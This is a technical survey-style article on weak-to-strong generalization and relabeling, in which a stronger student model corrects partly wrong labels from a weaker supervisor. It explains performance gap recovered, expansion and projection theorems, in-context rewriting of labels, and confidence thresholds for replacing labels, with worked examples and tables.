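# Relabeling by the strong student: how a model corrects the weak labels it is trained on

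## Weak labels, strong students and the idea of relabeling

Relabeling is a technique for training a machine-learning model on labels that are partly wrong. A label is the answer for a training example, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or the best move for a chess position. The model first learns from the faulty labels. Its own answers then replace some of them, and a model trains again on the revised set. This helps only if the new answers are more accurate than the labels they replace, which happens fairly often when the model is more capable than the person or program that wrote the labels.

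The weak supervisor is the less capable labeler, and its answers are called weak labels even when they are correct. The strong student is the more capable model. The ground truth is the set of correct answers, which experimenters use to measure performance and, in most methods, hide from the student.

Much of the interest comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. People train models partly by judging their output, and those judgments get less reliable as the output gets harder to follow. Someone who has to approve or reject a million lines of code will make mistakes, and the model may be able to recognize some of them. It is hard to measure what a model learns from such a person because nobody has the ground truth for tasks that people cannot judge.

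### A small model in place of the person

In the OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) got around this difficulty by using a small language model as the supervisor on tasks where the ground truth is known. They started from pretrained models, which have learned from large amounts of text but have not been trained on the task. They finetuned a small one (trained it further on the task) with ground truth and had it label new examples. Then they finetuned a large model on those weak labels alone, and another copy of the large model on ground truth. The score of the copy trained on ground truth is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could do with perfect labels.

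The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The tasks were answering yes-or-no questions adapted from 22 language datasets, finding the first move in chess puzzles, and predicting which of two chatbot responses a human rater preferred (reward modeling).

For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and used its answers on the other half as weak labels. Questions about the same passage always went into the same half. Without this split, the supervisor would partly be repeating ground truth it had seen, and its labels would make it look more capable than it was.

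Weak labels come in two forms. A hard label is just an answer. A soft label is a probability for each possible answer, say 70% yes and 30% no, so it also carries the supervisor's doubt. With the usual cross-entropy loss and a soft label of 0.7, the student pays

−[0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p)]

when it gives "yes" the probability p. The penalty is smallest at p = 0.7. A hard "yes" would push p all the way toward 1. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the language and reward-modeling tasks and hard ones, the supervisor's most likely move, for chess. The difference matters for relabeling, since putting a hard answer in place of a soft label changes how strongly the example pulls on the student as well as the direction of the pull.

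### Performance gap recovered

The standard measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%. The student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

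PGR compares a student with its own ceiling, so it is a poor way to rank different students. In an image experiment by Burns and colleagues, AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, supervised two stronger vision models. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 0.58. The other was more accurate, at 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 0.42. PGR is also sensitive to small changes when the supervisor and ceiling are close. If they are two points apart, a one-point change in the student's accuracy moves PGR by 0.5.

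In the main experiments, students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing, but the performance gap recovered (PGR) depended on the task. On the language datasets, PGR stayed above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors and was often above 0.5 for the largest students. In chess, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when the student and supervisor were close in size. Results for reward modeling were disappointing, with a PGR of roughly 0.1.

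The basic effect has also been found outside OpenAI. The interpretability team at EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with eight billion. The team found a positive PGR on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement.

High PGR values have been harder to get. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports that two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached 0.23 at best. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 on the same problem in five days. The agents' best method also reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). But when Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' label-correcting methods to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4,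 the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. A PGR measured on one pair of models and one dataset is weak evidence about another pair.

### Why the student improves on its labels and still copies errors

A pretrained student already has some grasp of, for example, what makes a film review negative, and the labels mostly serve to point it at that distinction. Suppose a supervisor judges reviews well except that it marks anything containing the word "not" as negative. The student could learn the rule "negative review", which fits most of the labels, or "negative review, or contains the word *not*", which fits all of them. The student's prior, meaning what it tends to answer because of its pretraining and architecture, favors the first rule, which is simpler and correct. EleutherAI describes weak-to-strong generalization in these Bayesian terms, with the data giving more support to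 the supervisor's shortcuts and the prior giving more support to the truth.

The student outperforms its supervisor partly because it fails to reproduce the weak labels exactly. A student that reproduced them perfectly, mistakes included, would have a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) also links the gain to the student's inability to fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors.

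The supervisor's accuracy therefore does not fully predict what the student will learn. In one test, Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features taken from a language model. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, the student could imitate it easily and hardly improved on it. The researchers then made labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct answers at random. The features did not predict these errors, and the student became far more accurate than its labels.

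An extreme version of the test put the supervisor's label into the text of every question, which made copying trivial, and average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a small mathematical counterpart for linear students. Two sets of supervisors with the same average squared error, 5, can leave the student with an error of 3 or 6, depending on whether the student can represent the largest component of the supervisors' error.

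### The student's slide toward its supervisor

The conflict between the student's prior and the weak labels is visible during training. In reward modeling, when the gap between the supervisor and the student was large, the student's accuracy on ground truth often rose at first and then fell well before the end of one pass through the data. The student had seen each example at most once, so the fall came from learning the pattern in the supervisor's errors rather than from memorizing individual examples.

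Burns and colleagues estimated how much performance is lost by training too long on weak labels. They stopped each run at the point where the model scored best against ground truth. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modeling. On the language tasks, PGR was 15 points higher than at the end of training, and 10 points higher than with a stopping rule that used only weak labels. Because the method requires ground truth, it can measure the loss but can't prevent it when only weak labels are available.

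A second sign of copying is the agreement between the two models, measured as the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Under plain finetuning, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the two share mistakes. For example, if the supervisor is right on 60 questions out of 100 and the student agrees with it on 80, they must be wrong together on at least 20.

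The worked example above can be filled in to show what this means for relabeling. The counts here are invented, for 100 yes-or-no questions with a supervisor at 60% and a student at 70%:

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 55 | 5 |
| Supervisor wrong | 15 | 25 |

The models agree on 80 questions and disagree on 20. Replacing the weak label with the student's answer in every disagreement would correct 15 labels and spoil 5, which raises label accuracy from 60% to 70%. A rule that replaced only the 15 wrong labels would raise it to 75%. Neither method can fix the 25 mistakes the models share, because nothing marks those labels as suspicious.

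Encouragingly, larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to imitate those mistakes.

### The basic procedure

Relabeling turns these disagreements into new training data. In its plainest form it has five steps:

1. Train the strong student on the weak labels.
2. Have the student predict an answer for each example in the training set.
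3. Compare each prediction with the existing label.
4. Replace some or all of the labels that differ with the student's answer.
5. Retrain a model on the corrected set.

One pass through the steps is a round, and the model from step 5 can begin another. Retraining is meant to give the new model cleaner labels to imitate. If the replacements were right more often than wrong, even a model that copied the labels perfectly would copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than they contained before.

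Relabeling schemes differ in who produces the new label, who decides whether to replace the old one, how many labels change in each round and whether the next model is trained from scratch. EleutherAI tried a direct version in which the student relabels everything it trained on. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tried a more cautious version in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, working with written answers to math problems, database queries and everyday instructions.

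| | EleutherAI | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the new label | The student, on its own training examples | Two students, each answering the half of the data it did not train on |
| Who decides | No one; the student's answer always stands | The weak supervisor, by comparing old and new answers |
| Labels open to change per round | All | At most 15% in the experiments with model supervisors |
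| Next model | Fresh copy of the pretrained model | Fresh copy of the pretrained model |

In step 2, a student is likely to repeat mistakes in the labels it has trained on, so Ye and colleagues split the dataset into halves and take a model's new answers only on examples it has not trained on. A related method, the auxiliary confidence loss, leaves the dataset unchanged and adds a term to the training loss that rewards the student for agreeing with its own current answers.

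### Where the idea comes from

Training a model on its own answers is an old idea in pattern recognition. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analyzed a detector that used its own output in place of a teacher, and proved that it never quite becomes the optimal detector, though in practice it does almost as well. The approach became known as self-training. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, applied it to deep neural networks by treating the class with the highest output on an unlabeled example as the true label. Work on noisy labels instead starts with a full set of labels, an unknown share of which are wrong, and some of its methods blend each label with the model's own prediction.

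*Self-Training*, a survey by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), describes how classical self-training starts with a small set of labeled examples that it treats as reliable, then extends that set with the model's guesses on unlabeled data. When the model contradicts one of the original labels, it is reasonable to assume the model is wrong. In weak-to-strong relabeling, that assumption is no longer safe because the supervisor is weaker than the student, and the student may have no trusted examples at all.

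A weak supervisor also tends to make the same mistake on similar examples, because of faulty reasoning or a social bias. With enough data, the student can average out random mistakes, but more data only reinforces these repeated ones. Burns and colleagues tried a loss function designed for noisy labels and found no improvement over ordinary cross-entropy.

This could be even harder with human supervisors. The large models in these experiments had no special training in imitating small ones, but models trained on vast amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including their mistakes. In the table of 100 questions, that would move some of the 15 cases that the student can repair into the 25 that nobody notices.

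## How the student produces a better label than the one it was given

A student that learns only from the supervisor's answers can still contradict some of them. Relabeling works if the student is usually right when the two disagree, as in the table of 100 questions, where it was right in 15 of the 20 disagreements. One approach is to train the student on the weak labels and rely on it to fail to learn some of the supervisor's mistakes. Another is to prompt the student to rewrite the labels without training it on them.

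### Wrong labels with correctly labeled neighbors

Lang and colleagues study the first approach, which they call pseudolabel correction. A pseudolabel is a label that comes from a model or a rule. Their main example uses IMDb movie reviews, which a crude rule labels by counting two words. The rule labels a review positive if it uses "incredible" more often than "horrible", labels it negative if it uses "horrible" more often, and otherwise leaves it unlabeled. A glowing review of a film about a horrible crime could get the wrong label.

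Suppose someone paraphrases that review, dropping "horrible" and adding "incredible". The meaning hardly changes, but the rule now gives the right label. A student that gives both versions the same label must be right about both or wrong about both. If it has learned the right label for the paraphrase, it will contradict the wrong label the rule gave the original.

The student corrects many labels only if two conditions hold. It must usually give similar examples the same answer, which Lang and colleagues call robustness. The data must also meet the expansion condition, which means that the neighbors of any large group of correctly labeled examples include a large share of the mislabeled ones.

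To state it formally, take all the examples with the same true answer, say "positive". Let G be the ones with correct labels and B the ones with wrong labels. For a set U of examples in G, let N(U) be all the neighbors of those examples. Expansion holds with constants c and q if

P(N(U) | B) > c · P(U | G)

for every relevant set U that makes up more than a share q of G. The relevant sets are those that some possible student answers correctly and in line with their neighbors. For example, if c is 0.8 and the student is right about 90% of the correctly labeled positive reviews, the neighbors of those reviews include at least 72% of the mislabeled ones.

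### From expansion to a bound on the student's errors

When there are only two possible answers, the student and the supervisor disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. This gives a simple count:

student's errors = disagreements + supervisor's errors − 2 × corrected labels

In the table of 100 questions, this gives 20 + 40 − 2 × 15 = 30. The more labels the student is sure to correct, the fewer errors it can make for a given number of disagreements.

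Expansion guarantees a minimum number of corrections. Suppose the supervisor's error rate on the class is α, the student is right about a share r of G, and it always answers neighbors alike. Then it is also right about at least a share cr of B, so the corrected labels make up at least αcr of the class. If r is at least 3/4, the count becomes

student's error ≤ disagreement + α(1 − 3c/2)

This is the theorem of Lang and colleagues for a perfectly consistent student. For other students, they add a penalty of 2α/(1 − 2α) times the share of examples whose neighbors get a different answer. They also require that α be below one half and that the student fit the weak labels well enough for r to reach 3/4. Without expansion, c is 0 and the bound is the disagreement plus the supervisor's error, so it cannot show that the student improves on the supervisor.

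A neural network is unlikely to be perfectly consistent, so a more general version of the theorem requires only that the student give most examples the same answer as most of their neighbors. This version also requires denser links between correctly labeled and mislabeled examples, so that the effect doesn't depend entirely on a small set of neighbors.

### Checking the condition on movie reviews

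Lang and colleagues tested this on the IMDb reviews. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns text into vectors. For each mislabeled review, they generated a paraphrase that contained neither of the rule's two words, then had GPT-4 rewrite one sentence of the paraphrase to include the word that produces the right label. They trained students on different samples of the data, measured c for each student and kept the smallest value.

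| True class | c | Supervisor's error | Disagreement | Bound on student's error | Student's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The disagreement and the student's error are the worst values from five training runs, and the bound is calculated with a tighter version of the formula. The student corrected most of the wrong labels on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the rule on positive ones, and the bound correctly separated the two cases.

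The test is small, and it favors the theory in two ways. Computing the worst possible c is infeasible, so the true value could be lower than the measured one. The reported bounds also match the formula with the inconsistency penalty set to zero, which would mean the student never treats two neighbors differently.

The choice of student matters too. A student that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", reproduce the rule exactly and correct none of its errors. The student built on SentenceBERT could not fit the rule that closely.

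### Why disagreement can equal improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a related result for students that predict numbers, such as the solubility of a molecule. They measure error as the average squared difference from the truth. Under their assumptions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement

where the disagreement is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 10 and the disagreement is 4, the student's error is at most 6. Measuring the disagreement takes no ground truth, so researchers can put a minimum on the student's improvement without knowing how accurate either model is.

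The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The student finds the function in its class that fits the weak labels best.
- The class is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two functions in it is also in it. This is true of linear functions, and so of a student that trains only its last, linear layer.
- The class contains the true function.

Suppose two identical houses are each worth 100 (in thousands of dollars), and the supervisor values one at 130 and the other at 110. The student cannot tell the houses apart and has to give both the same value, so its best fit to the labels is 120. The supervisor's squared errors are 900 and 100, which average 500. The student differs from the supervisor by 10 on each house, so the mean squared difference between them is 100. The student's own error is 20 on each house, so its mean squared error is 400, which equals 500 − 100. The student improves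 on the labels by averaging out the difference between the two valuations, but it keeps their average overvaluation of 20.

The general proof treats each function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their answers. Let t be the truth, w the supervisor and s the trained student. The student's class of functions is a convex set that contains t. Training picks the point in this set closest to w, so s is the projection of w onto the set.

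Because the set is convex, the student could move a small fraction λ of the way from s toward t and still be inside it. That move cannot bring it closer to w, since s is already the closest point:

‖w − s − λ(t − s)‖² ≥ ‖w − s‖²

Expanding the left side, canceling ‖w − s‖² and dividing by λ gives

−2⟨w − s, t − s⟩ + λ‖t − s‖² ≥ 0

As λ shrinks to zero, the last term disappears, leaving ⟨w − s, t − s⟩ ≤ 0. So the angle at s, between the direction to the supervisor and the direction to the truth, is at least 90 degrees. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the opposite side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two:

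‖w − t‖² ≥ ‖w − s‖² + ‖s − t‖²

The left side is the supervisor's error, and the right side is the disagreement plus the student's error. Rearranging gives the theorem. If the student can choose any linear function of its features, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the improvement equals the disagreement, as in the house example.

### What happens when the truth lies outside the student's class

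In practice, the student's class rarely contains the exact truth, and the number of labels is limited. Charikar and colleagues prove that the inequality still holds with extra error terms, which shrink as the student's best possible fit to the truth improves and as the number of labels grows.

In their simulations the improvement was close to the disagreement, but the extra terms can matter on real data. In one experiment, eight small transformers each supervised a much larger one on predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat. In all eight pairings, the student's error was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the supervisor's error minus the disagreement. The formula was still useful for choosing between supervisors, since the pairing with the lowest predicted error (0.90) also had the lowest actual error (1.07).

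Disagreement can also reflect a loss of accuracy. Charikar and colleagues repeated one simulation with much less pretraining data. The larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one, and its disagreement with the smaller network measured how much accuracy it had lost. A larger model is therefore not always stronger, and disagreement alone does not show whether accuracy rose or fell.

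The theorem does not cover classification, the task in most of the relabeling experiments. It also gives no reason to expect a further gain from training a second student of the same kind on the first student's answers, because the second student could fit those answers exactly.

### Mistakes the student can imitate

In both theories, the improvement depends on which mistakes the supervisor makes as well as how many. OpenAI found the same in its original weak-to-strong experiments, where simple classifiers corrected random errors in their labels but copied the mistakes of a supervisor that used some of the same features.

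The team also combined the two kinds of error. As the supervisor, it used a classifier with access to 300 of a language model's features. It flipped some of the supervisor's answers at random, then trained a student classifier with all the features on the altered answers. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips. It had removed the random flips and kept the supervisor's own mistakes, much as the student in the house example kept the shared overvaluation.

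A broader test used the language datasets. The researchers started from ground truth and made a set number of labels wrong, so that each set of labels was exactly as accurate as those of a real weak model. Only the choice of examples to mislabel varied:

- random examples
- the longest questions
- the shortest questions
- the questions on which a strong model trained on ground truth was least confident
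- the questions that this strong model answered correctly with the most confidence

The students' performance varied widely, even though every set of labels had the same accuracy. With random errors, students often kept improving until the end of training instead of starting to copy the supervisor's mistakes. When the errors were on the longest questions, students began to copy them much sooner than they did with a real weak model's labels.

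A student can easily learn a pattern based on length. The expansion condition would probably fail here too, because paraphrases of a long question are usually long, and a mislabeled question would therefore have mostly mislabeled neighbors. If the errors were random, most of its neighbors would be labeled correctly.

### Why the student should label held-out examples

A student can also memorize mistakes that follow no pattern. Training raises the probability that the student assigns to the given label on each example, and after several passes through the data a large network can memorize many individual labels. Its answer on a memorized example repeats the given label, so it provides no evidence about whether that label is right.

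In linear regression, the size of this echo is known exactly. The model's prediction for training example i is

ŷᵢ = hᵢyᵢ + a weighted sum of the other labels

where yᵢ is the example's own label and hᵢ, its leverage, is between 0 and 1. If the label is 10 too high and the leverage is 0.8, the mistake pushes the prediction up by 8. The average leverage equals the number of fitted parameters divided by the number of examples, so 800 parameters and 1,000 examples give an average of 0.8. A large neural network has no such simple formula, but it has more than enough parameters to memorize labels.

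The solution to this is to take each new label from a model that did not train on that example. The model's answer can't depend on the example's own label, so agreement between the two is stronger evidence that the label is correct. In iterative label refinement, Ye and colleagues therefore train one student on each half of the data and have it label the other half. The drawback is that each student learns from only half of the labels. Near-duplicates also have to stay in the same half, or a student could still learn an example's label from a near-duplicate in its training data.

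Some evidence suggests that students can answer well on examples whose labels they never saw. Lang and colleagues' student also classified the reviews that the word-counting rule had left unlabeled, with an error of at most 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones. It had no labels for those reviews, so it must have generalized from the labeled ones.

Held-out labeling does not correct mistakes that follow a pattern. If a supervisor marks every review containing "not" as negative, the same mistake appears in both halves of the data. Both students can learn it, and each will then reproduce the wrong labels in the other half.

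### Rewriting labels through prompting

A pretrained student can also propose new labels before it trains on any weak ones. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, do this with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a few weakly labeled examples to use as demonstrations.
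2. Put them in the student's prompt, followed by a question from the rest of the dataset.
3. Use the student's answer as the new label for that question, and repeat for the other questions.
4. Finetune the student on the new labels.

The prompt does not contain the weak label for the question being relabeled, so the student cannot copy it. This procedure also does not train the student, so the student cannot have learned the supervisor's mistakes through training, as it could in the split-half procedure. The demonstrations may still contain some of those mistakes.

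One experiment tried to teach a student model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, to talk like a pirate using answers from a smaller model, Falcon-7B. Asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon-7B got the pirate voice right but named John Wayne. GPT-3.5-Turbo, prompted with other pirate answers from Falcon-7B, used the same voice and correctly named Paul Newman. It took the style from the weak labels and the facts from its own pretraining.

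Somerstep and colleagues explain this by treating a language model as a mixture of "concepts", such as different personas or ways of solving a problem. When the model answers a question x after seeing some examples, the probability of an answer y is

P(y | examples, x) = Σₖ p(y | x, k) · p(k | examples, x)

Here p(y | x, k) is the strong model's distribution over answers to x under concept k, and p(k | examples, x) is the weight it gives that concept. The weak examples change only these concept weights, so they can make the pirate persona more likely without making the student's answers in that persona any less informed.

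### Why finetuning fails in this model and prompting succeeds

In the mathematical version of the argument, each concept is a linear function, and the supervisor uses a distorted version of the right one. A student that trains directly on the weak labels can learn any linear function, so it can learn the distorted one exactly. Its disagreement with the supervisor is then zero, so the theorem of Charikar and colleagues does not guarantee any improvement. Somerstep and colleagues also consider a student whose training keeps it close to its original state, but this constraint only mixes the supervisor's errors with the student's own tendency to use the wrong concepts.

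Prompting restricts the student to weighted averages of the concepts it already has. Somerstep and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an idealized procedure that projects the weak labels onto the set of these averages. The geometry is the same as in the proof above, but the set is much smaller, so the projected labels can retain less of the supervisor's error.

For actual prompting, they prove that the final student's error is at most about

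dσ²/n + Σ (αₖ/α\*) · exp(−mρ)

where the sum runs over the wrong concepts. The part dσ²/n is ordinary statistical error for a problem with d dimensions and noise σ², and it falls as the number n of rewritten labels grows. The rest comes from weight that the student still gives to wrong concepts. It depends on how common each wrong concept was to begin with (αₖ) compared with the right one (α\*), and falls exponentially with the number m of demonstrations. The rate ρ is lower for a worse supervisor, so a weaker supervisor has to provide more demonstrations.

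The proof relies on some strong assumptions: the concepts are clearly distinct, the student treats the demonstrations as independent, and the supervisor's mistakes don't resemble any of the wrong concepts. If a weak model's attempts at careful reasoning looked just like another model's careless reasoning, more demonstrations could make the student more certain of the wrong concept.

### Results on personas and mathematics

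Somerstep and colleagues tried the method on three tasks: adopting the pirate persona, explaining science with analogies, and solving math problems. The students were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, and the supervisors were small open models. On the persona task, GPT-4o graded the finetuned students from 1 to 10 for content (accuracy) and for style.

The table shows GPT-4o-mini's scores on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. For comparison, the researchers also trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on the weak labels and then trained GPT-4o-mini on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers.

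| Supervisor | Rewritten labels: content | Rewritten labels: style | Weak labels through GPT-3.5-Turbo: content | Weak labels through GPT-3.5-Turbo: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 7.33 | 7.99 | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Gemma-2B | 7.07 | 7.70 | 5.29 | 8.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.07 | 7.85 | 3.12 | 7.87 |
| Falcon-7B | 7.58 | 5.70 | 2.88 | 4.49 |

Rewriting the labels preserved much more of the student's accuracy, usually with slightly worse style. The difference in style was larger on a second test, AlpacaEval, where style scores with the first three supervisors were 5.7 to 6.7, compared with 7.3 to 8.7 for the chain of models.

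The persona task suits the method well because the student can already give the facts and only has to learn a voice. In mathematics, the supervision has to improve the student's accuracy. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo on weak solutions often made it much worse, while training it on rewritten ones made it better. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from the rewritten solutions.

Somerstep and colleagues argue that the right baseline is the student before it is trained on weak labels. A student that beats its supervisor may still perform worse than it did before that training. Performance gap recovered (PGR) does not show this, because it compares the student only with the supervisor and the ceiling.

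### Most of the gain can come from the prompt

Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, used a similar method with Llama2-70b as the student. They put four of the weak supervisor's solutions, chosen at random, in the student's prompt without knowing whether the solutions were correct, and had it solve the training problems. They kept a problem only if the student and the supervisor reached the same final answer, and then finetuned the student on the supervisor's solutions, its own or both.

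These are the results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with Gemma-2b as the supervisor:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 25.2% |
| Student finetuned on all weak solutions | 29.0% |
| Student prompted with four weak solutions, no finetuning | 56.5% |
| Student finetuned on selected solutions, best result | 60.1% |

Most of the improvement came before any finetuning. The student did much worse without demonstrations in its prompt, and the choice of demonstrations also mattered. With a more careful selection, the student reached 64.1% from prompting alone, and finetuning on the resulting solutions added only 0.7 points.

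On GSM8K, the method's first round keeps only the problems on which the student and supervisor agree, so the student's solutions can replace the supervisor's reasoning but not its final answers. In the second round, two finetuned students, one trained on the supervisor's solutions and the other on the student's own, solve all the training problems again. The answers they agree on become the new labels, which can differ from the supervisor's. With Gemma-2b as the supervisor, about 88% of the answers kept in the first round were correct. Agreement was much less reliable on MATH, a set of competition problems, where at most 46% of the answers in the training sets were correct.

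The reasoning itself seems to matter. Yang and colleagues found that students generally learned more from their own solutions than from the supervisor's. Accuracy alone can't explain this, because with Mistral-7b as the supervisor on GSM8K, the student's solutions contained errors slightly more often. The researchers suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would write itself.

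*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) gives a related result for students trained directly on weak labels. On GSM8K, a student trained on worked solutions scored 75.2%, just above its supervisor's 74.8%. A wrong answer without reasoning gives the student little to learn from except the mistake, and when both models gave only final answers, the student scored 13.6%, below its supervisor's 14.6%.

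Prompting can also make labels worse. Yang and colleagues had Llama3-8b-instruct supervise the larger Llama3-70b on OlympicArena, a set of very hard problems. The supervisor got 11.8% right, and the student prompted with its solutions got only 8.6%. The difference is only ten problems out of 313, but replacing the supervisor's answers with the student's would probably not have helped. The supervisor had already been trained to follow instructions, and four examples could not bring out all of the student's ability.

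### The error that rewriting leaves behind

Even when prompting works, it may not produce labels as good as the student is capable of. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, prove that rewritten labels have an error that does not go away with more data. They again treat the student as a mixture of concepts, and make these assumptions:

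- The questions are the same before and after alignment.
- The student already answers correctly under the right concept, so alignment only has to change how much weight each concept gets.
- The supervisor's labels differ from what the student would expect a weak model to write under the same concept.

A rewritten label then follows the distribution

Σₖ p(y | x, k) · q̂(k | x)

where q̂(k | x) is the weight the student gives concept k after reading the prompt. The label is as good as one from a properly aligned student only if these weights are exactly right. They usually are not, because a limited number of examples rarely rules out every wrong concept. Suppose the student should always talk like a pirate, but the prompt leaves it only 90% sure of this. About one in ten new labels will then be in an ordinary voice, whether it rewrites a thousand labels or a million. A model that learns from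 those labels will learn the mixture.

This result is compatible with the earlier theorem, in which the error from wrong concepts shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations in the prompt. The newer result applies to a prompt of fixed length, where the error stays above zero however many questions the student relabels. Longer prompts should still reduce it when the supervisor's mistakes don't resemble another concept.

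The student can also revise weak labels one at a time, with each label in the prompt next to its question. The weight left on a wrong concept k is then at most roughly

p(k | x) · exp(−aΔₖ²)

where a is a constant and Δₖ is the gap between the supervisor's typical answer and the answer the student would expect from a weak model using concept k. A large gap lets the student rule out the wrong concept. If the supervisor's answers are also far from what the student expects under the right concept, it may rule that one out as well.

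The *Limitations* paper also describes a procedure that avoids the leftover error. It estimates the concepts in the strong model's answers and in the weak labels, matches them, and combines the weights from the weak labels with the strong model's answers. It recovers the right distribution if there is enough data and the concepts are distinct enough to identify and match. Somerstep and colleagues present it as an ideal for comparison and doubt that it would be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

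The researchers tested a simple version of relabeling on personas. The student, GPT-4o-mini, answered sometimes in a desirable persona and sometimes in an undesirable one. The researchers grouped these answers by similarity, picked the group closest to the weak labels and finetuned the student on that group alone. This taught the student the desirable persona without making it less accurate. Rewriting the labels through prompting also preserved accuracy but taught the persona only partly. With only two personas to separate, the right group was much easier to find than it would be for most tasks.

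## Deciding which labels to replace

The effect of relabeling depends on how many labels change and how much more accurate the new ones are than the old. Suppose the student's answers replace a fraction r of all labels. If the student is right on a share p of those examples, and the old labels were right on a share q, then

change in label accuracy = r(p − q)

With only two possible answers, exactly one side of each disagreement is right, so q = 1 − p and the change is r(2p − 1). This is positive only if the student is right on more than half of the disputed labels.

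Suppose 70% of 10,000 yes-or-no labels are correct, and the student replaces 1,500 that it disagrees with. If the student is right on 1,000 of those, it spoils the other 500, and label accuracy rises to 75%. If it is right on only 675, it spoils 825, and accuracy falls to 68.5%.

With more than two possible answers, the student and the supervisor can both be wrong, so p can be below one half. If the student is right on 40% of the disputed math problems and the supervisor on 25%, replacing the 1,500 disputed labels in a set of 10,000 raises accuracy by 2.25 points, even though most of the new labels are wrong.

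### Setting a confidence threshold

The usual rule is to replace a label only if the student's confidence in a different answer exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold usually raises p but lowers r. The invented figures below extend the example to a student that disagrees with 2,500 of the 10,000 labels.

| Minimum confidence | Labels replaced | Student right | p | Label accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
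| 90% | 500 | 425 | 85% | 73.5% |
| 80% | 1,000 | 750 | 75% | 75% |
| 70% | 1,500 | 1,000 | 67% | 75% |
| None | 2,500 | 1,400 | 56% | 73% |

The strictest threshold has the highest p but leaves many wrong labels in place. Lowering it from 80% to 70% doesn't change the total number of correct labels, because the student is right on half of the 500 additional labels it replaces. Below 70%, the student is wrong more often than right.

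This student is overconfident. When it disagrees with a label at 70% to 80% confidence, it is right only half the time. If its confidence were accurate on disputed labels, a problem with two possible answers would need no threshold, because a model's preferred answer always has a probability of at least one half. The right threshold can also change during training, because a student that trains on its own answers may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

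### Calibration on disputed labels

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so answers it gives at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A model can be well calibrated over a whole dataset but poorly calibrated on the examples where it disagrees with the weak labels.

A student can be calibrated overall and still be overconfident where it disagrees with its supervisor. The student that was right on 675 of 1,500 disputed labels has an accuracy of 68.5% on all 10,000 examples, so it would be perfectly calibrated overall if it gave every answer a confidence of 68.5%. But it is right on about 73% of the examples where it agrees with the supervisor and only 45% of those where it disagrees. Replacing a disputed label whenever the student's confidence is above 60% would therefore replace all 1,500, including every one where the replacement is harmful.

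Disagreement is itself evidence that the student is wrong, especially if the supervisor is usually right. Suppose the student has confidence c, calibrated overall, the supervisor has accuracy a, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the odds that the student is right are

c/(1 − c) × (1 − a)/a

If the student's confidence, c, is 80% and the supervisor's accuracy, a, is 70%, the student is right in about 63% of their disagreements. If the supervisor's accuracy is 90%, that falls to 31%. The two are equally likely to be right when c = a, so the confidence required to replace a label should rise with the supervisor's accuracy.

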